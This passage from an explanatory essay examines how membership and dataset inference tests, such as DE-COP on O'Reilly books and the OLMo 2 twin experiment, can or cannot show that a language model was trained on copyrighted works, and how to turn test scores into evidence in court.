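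The best-known use of DE-COP on copyrighted books is in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025). The paper tests whether OpenAI trained on the paywalled parts of technical books from O'Reilly Media, which had no licensing agreement with OpenAI. Tim O'Reilly, a co-author, founded the publisher.

O'Reilly Media lent the researchers 34 books, which they split into 13,962 passages of about 120 words. The publisher lets anyone read chapters one and four of each book and the first 1,500 characters of every other chapter, so they counted that text as public and the rest as non-public. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the paraphrases. The researchers tested three OpenAI models: GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o Mini, whose training data ended in October 2023, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data ended in September 2021.

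For each model, the study left out two books used for calibration and any book published in the year the model's training data ended. That left 24 books for the two GPT-4o models and 26 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The study averaged the quiz scores within each book, then calculated an AUC for how well these averages separated books published before the training data ended from later ones.

| Model | AUC, non-public text |
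|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.54 |

The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's AUC runs from 0.60 to 0.96. It is wide because there are only 24 books, but it excludes 0.5, the AUC expected from guessing. GPT-4o's AUC for the public text was lower, at 0.64, and its interval of 0.36 to 0.93 includes 0.5.

It would be surprising if a model had learned the paywalled chapters better than the free ones, which anyone could copy. The researchers had only 1,965 public passages for GPT-4o against 8,997 non-public ones, so the public averages were noisier, which alone tends to lower the AUC. The gap in AUC passed one statistical test but disappeared when they compared more closely matched passages. They no longer treat it as evidence that the paywall made a difference.

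The main result held when Gemma and Qwen wrote the paraphrases, and when the researchers left out each book in turn. They also found that two of the books they had counted as unseen were "tainted". If GPT-4o did train on some of that text, counting those books as unseen would normally make the old and new books look more alike, so the true AUC might be higher.

The headline of an April 2025 announcement from the Social Science Research Council (SSRC, 2025) stated as fact that OpenAI's models had trained on non-public copyrighted content. But the revised paper calls the results preliminary and explains that a model's recognition of a text does not by itself establish that it trained on that text.

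### Objections to the O'Reilly result

GPT-4o might score well on the quiz simply because it is good at telling human writing from machine writing. If so, it would score well on every book, including those published after October 2023. The AUC compares the same model's scores on old and new books, so a general preference for human writing should cancel out, provided that the old and new books are equally easy to tell from their paraphrases.

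Real passages from older books might be easier for a model to tell from paraphrases than those from newer books. A model has trained on much more text about a programming language that was popular in 2019 than about a tool released in 2024, which could help it detect when a paraphrase gets a technical detail slightly wrong. Some authors may also have used a chatbot to draft parts of their 2024 books, which would make the real passages harder to tell from the paraphrases. Both effects would raise the AUC even if OpenAI had never trained on an O'Reilly book.

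Rosenblat and colleagues reply that each question compares a passage with paraphrases that keep its names, dates and ideas. They also note that GPT-4o Mini has the same cutoff date but showed almost no recognition. This makes a crude difference between old and new books unlikely, but there could still be a subtle one that only the larger model can detect. A smaller model may also memorize less of its training data.

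GPT-3.5 Turbo's low score is easier to interpret because Hallinan and colleagues found that DE-COP worked well on GPT-3.5 with famous novels. The model either did not train on many of the O'Reilly books or did not retain enough of their text for DE-COP to detect.

The text could also have reached GPT-4o without OpenAI getting past the paywall. All the O'Reilly books were in LibGen, and some passages may have appeared in public articles or on other websites. The route matters for a claim that OpenAI broke through a paywall, but hardly matters for a claim that it reproduced the books.

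The evidence as a whole makes it fairly likely that GPT-4o trained on text from a good number of O'Reilly's older books, including text the publisher did not offer for free. It is weaker evidence about any single book. The AUC measures how well the quiz separates two groups of books, and a high score for a particular title might come from its subject or style. Nobody knows how often the quiz wrongly flags a technical book, because measuring that would require a large set of similar books known to be absent from GPT-4o's training data.

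An O'Reilly author who wanted to sue over one title would need better evidence, such as OpenAI's records of what it downloaded. The study also offers no evidence about the models OpenAI has released since GPT-4o, which it may have trained on different data.

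## Measuring how often the test is wrong

The O'Reilly quiz has an unknown error rate. According to Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, so does every other membership test on a commercial model, and they expect the same of better future tests. A claimant whose book scores high has to show that it would probably have scored lower if the developer had never trained on it, but nobody can observe that lower score.

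Their argument depends on what a false-positive rate counts. Suppose a developer collected the short story about the heron and then flipped a coin. On heads, it trained on everything it had collected. On tails, it deleted the story and trained on the rest. The null hypothesis, which the claimant has to defeat, is that the coin landed on tails. The false-positive rate is then:

false-positive rate = (models trained without the story that the test flags) ÷ (all models trained without the story)

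To measure how often the test wrongly flags a story, someone would have to train many models on the developer's data without that story. If the test flagged the story in ten models out of a thousand, its false positive rate would be 1%. But the claimant does not know what else was in the data or exactly how the developer trained the model, and even a single training run would cost far too much.

Researchers usually avoid the computation needed to train more models. They score several hundred texts that the existing model cannot have trained on and report the share that the test flags. That share is the false positive rate for those texts, which can differ from the rate for the disputed text. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example. Suppose that, by some accident of training, the disputed text gets a very low loss from half of the models that never trained on it, while every other unseen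 text always gets a high loss. The other texts produce no false positives, so the researcher reports a rate of 0%, although the true rate for the disputed text is 50%.

A tester can avoid this problem with a different kind of test, which compares the disputed text with alternatives that were equally likely to have been in its place. Such alternatives are hard to find for a text that already exists.

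### Newer texts as a comparison

It is easiest to be sure that a text was not used in training if it was published after the model's training data ended. But such texts differ from older ones in ways unrelated to training. For example, a Wikipedia article written in 2023 may mention events from 2023.

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) measures how well used and unused texts can be separated without querying any model. One collection it examines, WikiMIA, contains Wikipedia articles about events from before 2017, which most language models trained on, and articles from 2023 or later. A program that only looked for dates in each text caught 52.3% of the older articles at a 5% false-positive rate. The best published membership test, Min-K%++, which had access to a model, caught 43.2%. A second program, which learned which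 words are typical of each group, caught 94.7%.

They got similar results on all eight collections that they examined. The table shows five.

| Collection | Measure | Best published test | Program that never queries the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia) | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (books) | AUC | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Project Gutenberg (out-of-copyright books) | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |
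| LAION-MI (image captions) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The Gutenberg result shows how small a difference can reveal which group a book belongs to. The collection's creators had limited both groups to books first published between 1850 and 1910. But Project Gutenberg had changed the header it adds to its files, so a link ending in ".htm" in the older files ended in ".html" in the newer ones. When Das and colleagues used only the text of the books, their program still caught 16.6%.

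The comparison is a little unfair to the membership tests, because most of these programs learned from labelled examples of both groups, which a membership test normally doesn't get. It therefore doesn't prove that the tests were detecting dates and file formats, but it does mean that a good score on one of these collections is no evidence that a test detects training.

The O'Reilly study also compared older books with newer ones. A blind baseline for its quiz would be the score of a capable model that was certain not to have trained on any of the books. If that model also did better on the older books, something other than training would explain part of GPT-4o's AUC of 0.82.

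### Texts from either side of the cutoff

Researchers have tried to remove the difference in age by comparing texts published just before the cutoff with texts published just after it. One group did this for OpenLLaMA, an open model whose training data ended in February 2023, by comparing arXiv papers from that month with arXiv papers from March.

The two groups still differ when the window is only one month. Das and colleagues found that the March papers were about 25 times as likely to mention GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March. In this comparison, the last row of the table, a list of telltale words did slightly better than the best membership test. Both did very badly, so the narrow window had removed most of the difference between the groups and most of the test's apparent success.

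Zhang and colleagues think that a perfectly matched window would still be of little use to a claimant. It can only support a claim about texts published shortly before the cutoff, and the stated cutoff may be wrong. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of its training data is later than its official cutoff. A developer may instead have stopped collecting from a particular source before the cutoff. If a developer with an April 2023 cutoff last scraped a newspaper in 2022, the newspaper's March 2023 articles would correctly test negative, even though the developer had copied twenty years of earlier ones. Recent articles have also had less time to spread to other websites, and a text that occurs only once is the hardest kind to detect.

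### Unpublished drafts

An author could instead compare the published text with drafts that never left their computer. The drafts have the same author and subject, but the developer cannot have trained on them. If the model assigns a much higher probability to the published version, the author could argue that the developer must have trained on it.

Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a book changes the rest of the web. They imagine that J.K. Rowling chose Harry Potter's name at random and could as easily have called him Leo Osborne, a name that is equally common according to UK statistics. In their example, a developer trains a model only on freely licensed text such as Wikipedia, with every excerpt from the books removed. The model will still assign a higher probability to the real book than to a version about Leo Osborne, because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter. A fair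 comparison would require replacing the name everywhere on the web and retraining the model.

This false positive would matter in court, unlike one caused by a reprint of the newspaper's own article, because the imaginary developer copied none of Rowling's text. The objection is much weaker for obscure works. Hardly anyone writes about a consultant's report on drainage, so publishing it barely affects what else a developer collects. Drafts of the report would make a poor comparison because the final version has usually been edited, and polished prose may be more predictable to a model whether or not the model was trained on it.

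### A twin for OLMo 2

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI publishes the weights of its OLMo models, their training data, the order in which the data was used and the training settings. With these, Banaei and colleagues could build the comparison that a claimant against a commercial developer lacks.

They reran the last stage of OLMo 2 1B's basic training, replacing 24,081 of about 12.2 million chunks of text (about one in 500) with documents chosen by coin flip from their 7,814 matched pairs. The model from the institute's original run served as the twin, which had the same training apart from those replacements.

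To make sure that the supposedly new documents were new, they searched 8.3 tebibytes of earlier training data for shared passages of 40 words or more, and replaced 156 candidates that had one. Their main results come from 4,832 pairs of scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the StackExchange question-and-answer sites, each inserted once.

Because the documents used in training were chosen at random, they differ from the left-out documents only by chance. The share of left-out documents that a test flags is therefore a sound measure of its false-positive rate, but only as an average over documents of these kinds.

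The researchers measured how much more probable each document was under the new model than under the twin. This gain was larger for the inserted document than for its partner in 85.4% of pairs, but gains varied so much that a document with a large gain was often one the researchers had left out. The table shows the share of inserted documents that each test caught when its cutoff allowed 1% false positives. The plain ratio is the reference ratio.

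| Reference model | One cutoff, plain ratio | One cutoff, standardized | Cutoff per type of text, plain ratio | Cutoff per type of text, standardized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The twin | 3.8% | 8.8% | 16.5% | 31.4% |
| Same data, different order | 3.7% | 8.1% | 8.2% | 20.2% |
| Public version from before this stage | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 2.6% |

A tester who used the twin and the plain ratio to examine 1,000 inserted documents and 1,000 left-out ones would flag 38 of the inserted documents and 10 of the left-out ones.

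The standardized score also considers how reliable each document's average is:

standardized score = average difference per token ÷ (standard deviation of the differences ÷ √number of tokens)

Suppose two documents both have an average difference of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.6. For one with 100 tokens, the divisor is 0.06 and the score is 0.5. For one with 3,600 tokens, the divisor is 0.01 and the score is 3. The longer document is stronger evidence because random variation is less likely to produce that average over so many tokens. (The researchers counted somewhat fewer tokens than each document contains, because neighbouring tokens tend to rise and fall together.)

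Separate cutoffs help because the scores of left-out papers rose much more than those of left-out Wikipedia pages or StackExchange posts. A single cutoff has to be high enough for the papers, so it misses most of the inserted posts. With a separate cutoff for each kind of text, the plain ratio caught 52% of the StackExchange posts and 5.5% of the papers. Many of the posts are short and formulaic, and their scores vary little. A novel or a long magazine article probably behaves more like a paper. The posts' cutoff depends on the ten highest scores among 1,000 left-out posts, so it is less certain than the round percentage suggests.

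Someone testing a commercial chatbot usually has no reference model. The tests that don't need one, including average loss, Min-K% and Min-K%++, had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.57 in this experiment. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best caught 1.6% of the inserted documents, while flagging documents at random would have caught 1%.

### Evidence from a collection

A publisher with many works can average over them. Across the pairs, the extra gain from inserting a document had a mean of 0.022 and a standard deviation of 0.031. The mean is 0.71 standard deviations above zero. Banaei and colleagues worked out how many pairs a tester would need to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm:

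number of pairs = (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ 0.71² ≈ 12.3

The tester therefore needs 13 pairs. The average has to be at least 1.645 standard errors above zero to limit false alarms to 5%, and the extra margin of 0.842 gives an 80% chance of reaching that threshold. When the researchers repeatedly drew 13 of their own pairs at random, the test detected the insertion in 81% of the draws. They needed 14 pairs when the reference model was trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was the public version from before this stage.

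These numbers hold only if the developer used all of the claimant's texts. If it had used only half of them, the average effect would be half as large, and the tester would need about four times as many pairs, or roughly 50. A positive result also would not show which works the developer used.

The comparison texts must be of the same type as the claimant's, and the tester must know that they were absent from training. Banaei and colleagues instead compared 13 papers with StackExchange posts, having put neither in the training data. In more than 99.9% of trials, the test falsely indicated that the model had trained on the papers.

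The cause was the domain effect, in which training on papers makes papers in general more predictable. Left-out papers gained 0.042 per token, while left-out Wikipedia pages gained 0.011 and StackExchange posts 0.007. Because the papers all share this rise, averaging over more of them only makes the tester more confident in the wrong answer.

A newspaper that compared its articles with blog posts could easily conclude, wrongly, that a developer had copied them. Suppose the developer licensed a large archive from a rival paper and used nothing from the newspaper itself. The newspaper's articles would probably still be more predictable to the model than the blog posts, since both papers cover the same events in a similar style.

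### Repetition, fading and later training

The trace of a document grew almost in proportion to the number of times the researchers inserted it, up to 32 copies. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test caught 6% of papers inserted once, about 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times, and 79% of those inserted eight times.

The researchers also saved the model every 1,000 steps to track each document's effect over time. A document's extra probability jumped when the model trained on it, then faded as training continued. For documents inserted near the start of the stage, it peaked at 0.084 per token, and 21% of that remained at the end. For documents inserted near the end, it peaked at 0.022, and 82% remained. Both groups finished at about 0.018. The early documents' extra probability had more time to fade, but it also started higher because the weight updates shrink during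 this stage. These two effects might not balance under a different training schedule.

The further training that turns a model into a chatbot lowered the AUC, but 89% of the average effect remained. The documents that stood out afterwards often differed from those that stood out before. For StackExchange posts, the easiest type to detect, the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.75. This training weakens a claimant's test of a chatbot much less when the test uses a large collection than when it uses a single post.

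The version of the text also matters. The researchers inserted some papers as source files, which include formatting commands, and then scored the same papers as text taken from PDFs. The PDF text showed only about 35% of the effect, with a wide margin of error (10% to 53%). A publisher that scores its own clean manuscript may therefore miss much of the trace left by a scraped copy.

For long papers, scoring more of the text raised the AUC from 0.59 with the first 16 tokens to 0.73 with the first 4,096, but scoring the rest added almost nothing.

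### Larger models and stronger attacks

Several features of the OLMo experiment probably made detection easier than it would be in practice. The researchers inserted the documents during the last 50 billion tokens of basic training, after the model had already trained on four trillion. Each inserted copy began at the start of a training chunk, and the researchers later scored it in that same position, whereas documents in ordinary training can begin anywhere. The 31.4% also needs confirmation on another model, because the researchers had planned only the plain ratio in advance and added the standardized score, the separate cutoffs and the collection tests later. The model they tested had one billion weights, which is tiny by commercial standards.

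Evidence on how detection changes with model size is mixed. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used LiRA on models of increasing size and increased the training data in proportion. The AUC showed no clear trend. It was 0.59 for a model with 10 million weights, 0.70 for 85 million, 0.69 for 302 million, 0.55 for 489 million, 0.65 for 604 million and 0.55 for one billion. When they kept the amount of data fixed, membership was consistently easier to detect in larger models. Commercial developers commonly increase both, so it is hard to extrapolate from either result.

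For a model with one billion weights, the plain ratio's AUC of 0.77 with OLMo's twin is much higher than the 0.55 that Hayes and colleagues got from LiRA, probably because the reference models differed. OLMo's twin had the same training data apart from the inserted documents, while Hayes and colleagues trained each reference model on a different random half of the collection, which is closer to what an outsider could do. Their test also covered texts from any point in training, and they too found texts from late in training easier to detect.

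Chen, Han and Miyao (2025), in *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack*, tested larger open models with up to 13 billion weights. They ran 11 methods thousands of times each, varying the subject, text length and model size, and took members and non-members mostly from the same collections. The AUC was usually between 0.50 and 0.52. It rose a little with model size, and most methods did no better than simple ones such as average loss.

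A few of their experiments had much better results, including one AUC of 0.92. Some of this may be luck, since with 100 texts in each group, the smallest number they used, random guessing gets an AUC above 0.55 about one time in nine. Different methods also did well in different experiments, so a claimant who tried all 11 methods would have a good chance of finding one that seemed to work. The best cutoff varied with the subject and the size of the model, so an expert cannot set one on a small open model and apply it to a large commercial one.

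Stronger results usually come from fine-tuned models. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a test that uses only the positions where the model's top prediction is wrong. Fine-tuning on a text raises the probability of the correct token at many of those positions, and the test detects the rise by comparing the model with the public version from before fine-tuning. That version is an excellent reference because it differs only in lacking the new data. No such reference exists for a model's main training as a whole, because the weights are random before it begins. A good result on fine-tuned models is therefore weak support for a claim that a book was in a chatbot's main training data.

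### How far the objection reaches

Hayes and colleagues measured how often something like Zhang and colleagues' example, a text that half of all models would wrongly flag, happens in practice. They trained 127 copies of a model with 302 million weights on the same 500,000 documents, changing only the order of the documents. The AUC was about 0.75 each time. With the cutoff set for a 2% false-positive rate, about 18% of the training documents were flagged by roughly half of the copies and missed by the rest. The same was true of only 0.03% of the unused documents.

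The problem affected only about three in 10,000 unused documents in this experiment. The mismatched comparison texts that Das and colleagues found seem to be a much greater danger to a claimant.

Hayes and colleagues argue that a correct flag on one of the unstable documents is not a reliable sign of membership, because a different order of training might have reversed it. This seems too strict. If the test flags a text for half of the models trained on it and for very few of the others, a flag is still evidence of training. The instability is a much better reason to distrust a negative result, since the same text could have tested positive if the training data had been shuffled differently.

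Even a carefully chosen cutoff may not produce the intended false-positive rate. In experiments with classifiers of images and shopping records, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports that the actual rate differed from the intended one when the tester set the cutoff using only their own reference models. An outsider testing a language model would also have to set the cutoff this way.

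These rates also hold only if nobody has tampered with the training data. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone who can alter the data can make a test give the wrong answer about a chosen text, even if the test counts close variants of the text as members. It also proved that more accurate tests are easier to fool in this way. This was a laboratory demonstration, but the developer controls the training data and, in a lawsuit, has an interest in the result.

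Zhang and colleagues' main point holds for a commercial model whose training data is secret. A claimant who tests ordinary text that is already published cannot put a reliable upper limit on the false-positive rate, though Zhang and colleagues accept a few other designs, such as planting random strings before publication. Even knowing the rate would not be enough. In the OLMo experiment, the ideal reference with a single cutoff missed 96% of the papers, pages and posts at a 1% false-positive rate.

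The claim that membership inference "cannot" prove a model was trained on a work is too broad for models with a public training recipe. A reference model trained on the same data in a different order recovered 92% of the exact twin's advantage over guessing, so an exact twin isn't necessary. But building such a reference requires the developer's training data, and anyone who has that data can search it for the claimant's book.

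## Turning a test score into a probability

Suppose a claimant's test, with a known false-positive rate of 1%, flags an article. The 1% is the chance of a flag if the developer did not use the article, so the claimant's lawyer would be wrong to tell the court it is 99% certain that the developer used it. The court needs the probability that the developer used the article given the flag, which also depends on how often the test flags articles the developer used and on how likely the use was before anyone ran the test.

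### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much a flag should change someone's mind:

likelihood ratio = true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate

In the OLMo 2 experiment, the plain ratio with one cutoff flagged 3.8% of the inserted documents at a 1% false-positive rate. A used document was therefore 3.8 times as likely to be flagged as an unused one, and this figure is the likelihood ratio.

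To apply the ratio, someone has to start with odds, which are the chance that the developer used the article divided by the chance that it did not. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 10% is odds of 1/9. Then:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

If the starting probability is 50%, the new odds are 3.8, and the new probability is 3.8 ÷ 4.8, or 79%. If the starting probability is 10%, the new odds are 3.8 ÷ 9 = 0.42, and the new probability is 0.42 ÷ 1.42, or 30%. In the second case the developer probably did not use the article, even though the test flagged it.

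The strongest result in that experiment, a true-positive rate of 31.4%, gives a likelihood ratio of 31.4, which raises a prior probability of 10% to 78%. For scientific papers alone, however, Banaei and colleagues measured a true-positive rate of only 12.5%.

| Probability before the flag | After, ratio 3.8 | After, ratio 12.5 | After, ratio 31.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.8% | 2% | 6% |
| 5% | 17% | 40% | 62% |
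| 10% | 30% | 58% | 78% |
| 50% | 79% | 93% | 97% |

Lawyers call it the prosecutor's fallacy to treat a 1% false-positive rate as 99% certainty that a flagged work was used. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar, 2025) uses likelihood ratios to explain how forensic examiners can avoid it. The *RSS Guide to Statistics and Probability for Advocates* (Council of the Inns of Court and Royal Statistical Society, 2019) also covers the opposite mistake, the defence fallacy. A developer's lawyer would commit it by arguing that a flag on this article is worthless because the test would flag ten thousand of any million unused articles. The flag still raises the odds that the article was used to 3.8 times what they were before.

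A stricter cutoff does not always produce better evidence. When Banaei and colleagues allowed only 0.1% false positives, the plain ratio identified 0.19% of the inserted documents, so its likelihood ratio fell to 1.9. The standardized score's likelihood ratio rose from 8.8 to about 29. Both figures at the stricter cutoff depend on about five unused documents, so neither is precise.

The likelihood ratio is also only as reliable as the estimate of the false-positive rate. If the real rate for the claimant's kind of article is 3% and the true-positive rate stays at 3.8%, the ratio drops to about 1.3, and a flag is almost no evidence that the article was used in training.

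A developer might run the same test and offer a negative result in its defence. The likelihood ratio for a negative result is the share of used documents that the test misses divided by the share of unused documents that it correctly classifies as unused, or 0.962 ÷ 0.99 = 0.97. That lowers a 50% probability that the work was used to 49%. Even the test with the 31.4% detection rate lowers it only to 41%, so neither result would clear the developer.

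### Where the starting probability comes from

The prior is the probability, before the test, that a work was used in training. For some works, the prior alone is enough to decide whether the work was used. If an article appeared after the developer had stopped collecting text, the prior is zero, and multiplying it by any likelihood ratio gives zero. If a developer admits that it trained on all of Books3 and a novel is on the list of Books3 titles, the prior is close to 100%.

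The test matters most for works between these extremes. Suppose an essay is on a web page in Common Crawl, and the developer's technical report states that its filters kept one Common Crawl page in ten. A reasonable prior for the essay is about 10%. It should be lower if the site's robots.txt file blocked the crawlers, and higher if other websites had copied the essay.

Finding a work in a dataset that the developer probably used can be much stronger evidence than a test on a single text. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a novel was used in training, then finds it in such a dataset and raises the probability to 99%. A test result would need a likelihood ratio of 891 to have the same effect.

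The prior must leave out anything the test will measure. Suppose a chatbot continues an article almost word for word, and the newspaper's expert raises the prior for that reason. If the expert then also counts the model's low average loss on the article, that is largely counting the same evidence twice. Likewise, two flags from different tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 3.8, can't be multiplied to give 14.4, because both tests use the same token probabilities. When Banaei and colleagues combined the reference ratio with Min-K%, the true-positive rate at 1% false positives rose only from 3.8% to 5.0%.

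According to the University of Dundee's *Probabilities for propositions*, an expert witness in the UK comments on the evidence and leaves the probability of the claim itself to the judge or jury. The expert therefore would not usually choose the prior.

### Testing ten thousand articles

Suppose a newspaper tests 10,000 articles, of which the developer used 1,000 in training. With a true positive rate of 3.8% and a false positive rate of 1%, the test correctly flags 38 of the used articles and wrongly flags 90 of the other 9,000. If a complaint listed all 128 flagged articles, the developer would not have used roughly 70% of them. The complaint would also leave out 962 articles that the developer had used.

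If a newspaper ran a test with 99% specificity on 10,000 of its articles, the test would flag about 100 even if the developer had used none of them. Flagging 100 articles would therefore not, by itself, show that the developer had used any.

The newspaper could still argue from the 28 extra flags that the developer used some of its work, though it couldn't identify which articles. If each unused article has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, 10,000 unused articles would produce 128 or more flags less than one time in 200. But a real false-positive rate of 1.28% would produce about the same total even if the developer had used none of the articles, and no outsider can measure the rate that precisely for a commercial model.

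Banaei and colleagues tried to identify individual training documents with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a common statistical method that limits the share of mistakes among the items it flags. They set that limit at about 5%. The procedure requires a more extreme score when few documents stand out. With the plain ratio, it flagged no documents, even when half of the candidates had been in the training data. With the standardized score and half of the candidates used, it flagged an average of 54 of the 4,832 inserted documents, along with three that the researchers had left out. When only one candidate in 20 had been used, it flagged essentially none.

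### Choosing which results to show

A plaintiff could hide most of its tests. Suppose a publisher tests 500 books, the test flags five, and the publisher sues over those five without disclosing the other results. The judge sees a test with a 1% false positive rate that came back positive for every book in the case. But that test would flag about five of the 500 books even if the developer had used none of them.

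Trying many tests, excerpts and cutoffs on a single book has the same effect. Twenty independent attempts, each with a 1% false-positive rate, have an 18% chance of producing at least one flag on an unused book. Attempts on the same book overlap, so the actual chance would be lower, but nobody can calculate it afterwards without a record of what the expert tried.

Honest researchers have the same problem. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) tried six ways of cleaning their scores before a statistical test, running each on 20 kinds of text that the model had not trained on. Three of the six produced at least one false alarm, on excerpts from Books3, from patents or from both. They then recommended a version that had produced none. That is a sensible way to develop a method, but the recommended version's clean record is partly a result of how it was chosen, so it needs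 to be tested on new texts.

The remedy is to write the protocol before running any test. It should list the works and the exact text of each, the model version, the test, the comparison texts and the cutoff, and state what the claimant will do with a negative result. *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for US judges, suggests that courts could in some cases require a detailed plan of the study and its analysis before data collection begins. It also recommends asking experts what other approaches they considered and what the results were. A lawyer could evade that question by hiring several experts and calling only the one with the best result. Kaye and Stern cite an expert panel that considered this improper unless the lawyer tells the testifying expert about the earlier experts.

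A plan lets a judge count how many chances the claimant had to get a positive result, but it does not fix a bad test.

### Testing a whole collection

Researchers call a test of many works together dataset inference. Maini and colleagues adapted it to language models, using a writer who suspects that a developer trained on their books as the example. The procedure has four steps:

1. The writer supplies passages from the published books and a set of comparison passages that the developer cannot have seen, such as unpublished drafts. A neutral third party splits both sets in half.
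2. The third party runs many membership tests on every passage. Maini and colleagues used 52.
3. On one half, a simple statistical model learns which combination of the 52 scores best separates the published passages from the comparison passages.
4. On the other half, the third party applies that combination and uses a t-test, which checks whether the averages of two groups differ by more than chance would explain.

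Using separate halves matters because 52 scores can always be weighted to show some difference between two groups if the weights are fitted and tested on the same passages.

Pooling works because averaging cancels some of the random variation but keeps any effect that all the used texts share. The researchers tried the method on Pythia models with 20 parts of the Pile, from which the developers had randomly held out some texts. With 1,000 passages, it detected the use of all 20 parts, and for more than half of them about 100 passages were enough. When both groups consisted of unused texts, the recommended version gave no false alarms.

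The method also works on other media, but the number of works it needs varies. In *CDI*, Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2025) found that 70 pictures were enough for one image generator, while another, trained on a larger dataset at high resolution, needed 2,000. In *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models*, Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues (2025) needed 20 clips for a model trained on 46,000 clips and 900 for a model trained on about 4,000 hours of audio. They point out that most of these numbers exceed what an individual artist is likely to have, though a record label could have enough.

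As before, a positive result at the 1% level does not mean a 99% probability of use. But tests on collections have much higher likelihood ratios than tests on single works. The OLMo 2 test on 13 matched pairs has an 80% chance of detecting use and a 5% chance of a false alarm, so its ratio is 16, and a positive result raises a prior of 10% to 64%. A negative result has a ratio of 0.20 ÷ 0.95 = 0.21, which lowers a prior of 50% to 17%. A developer could reasonably offer a negative result in its defence against a claim that it used the entire collection.

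### What the comparison texts must be like

All these experiments drew the comparison texts at random from the same source as the disputed ones. A claimant can rarely do that, and small differences between the two sets of texts can be enough to invalidate the test.

Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, shuffled a single blogger's posts and divided them into three groups. They trained a Pythia model further on one group, then compared the other two, neither of which the model had trained on. The test should have found nothing, but it reported use in all five versions of the experiment, with p-values of 0.002 or less. A difference that large should arise by chance at most once in 500 tests. A separate program trained to tell the two groups apart did only slightly better than guessing, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.59.

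Zhao and colleagues explain that each post has its own subject and vocabulary, and that the gap tended to grow as they took more passages from each post. The t-test counts every passage as a separate piece of evidence, but 25 passages from a post about one subject are closer to one piece of evidence than to 25. The same problem arises when a novelist divides two books into a thousand passages.

One proposed method generates the comparison texts with a language model trained to continue the author's own writing. Asking GPT-4 for paraphrases didn't work because words like "remarkable" and "moreover" gave them away. To correct for the remaining differences, the method trains one program to tell real from generated passages by the text alone, and another that also receives the membership scores. If the second program does better, the improvement is attributed to the use of the real passages in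 training. This kept false alarms low in experiments, but it assumes that the first program has found every difference in the writing itself. The large model being tested might detect a subtle difference that the smaller program missed, and the improvement would then look like proof of use.

### Which works did the developer use?

A positive result for a publisher's collection is evidence that the developer used some of it. Dubiński and colleagues mixed unused pictures into the collections they tested and found that the test could still come back positive when more than half of the pictures were unused, or more than 80% for some models. If a photo agency with 1,000 pictures gets a positive result, the developer may have used anywhere from fewer than 200 to all of them.

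Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, try to estimate the share of an owner's collection that was used in training. They use a different kind of image generator to make altered versions of the owner's pictures as the unused comparison set. On one large model, the estimate was off by about six percentage points on average. They did not test collections from which the developer had used nothing, so the method is not suitable for proving any use at all.

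They seem to be mistaken in connecting the estimate to the US fair use factor on the amount of a work taken. That factor compares what the defendant took with the individual copyrighted work. A developer that copied 300 of an agency's 1,000 photographs in full took 100% of each of the 300, so 30% is not the relevant figure for any of them.

The share still does not identify which photographs were used, and that usually matters in a copyright case. A US owner generally has to register a work before suing over it, and statutory damages depend on the number of works infringed. Suppose the agency owns 400 of its 1,000 photographs, has registered 100 of those, and has a licence to distribute the other 600. If the developer used 300 of the 1,000 at random, it probably used about 30 of the registered ones. It could have used far fewer if it mostly scraped recent photographs that the agency had not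 yet registered. The agency would do better to test only the 100 registered photographs, though the result still wouldn't show how many of them it could claim damages for.

Getty's lawsuit in London shows what can happen when a claimant knows that a developer used part of a collection but not which part. Stability had admitted using "at least some images" from Getty's websites, which is about what a positive collection test would establish. Thomas M. Barwick Inc, which licensed its pictures to Getty, wanted to sue on behalf of more than 50,000 other copyright owners who had also licensed work to Getty. *RepresentAItive Actions* (McCormick and Patel, 2025) describes Stability's objection that each owner would have to show that their content was used in training, that their copyright was infringed and that they were entitled to damages.

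On 14 January 2025 the High Court refused to let the representative claim proceed. Because no definitive list of the training images existed, the court could not identify the members of the group (Wilkins 2025, *High Court judge determines against representative claims*). Global Legal Post's *Blow for Getty Images after UK judge removes class representative* quotes the judge as seeing no basis for finding that "any particular person qualifies as a member of the class proposed". The owners' different licence agreements with Getty were a further obstacle. In *Bartz*, by contrast, the parties were able to use the pirate libraries' catalogues to produce a list of titles.

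The judge suggested sample cases as an alternative to 50,000 separate claims. By the trial, Getty was relying on 13 representative examples for its claim about Stable Diffusion's outputs, according to Mondaq's *A win for AI developers*. Sampling could also help with membership if the developer agreed to search its files for a random selection of works, though a collection test could not replace that search.

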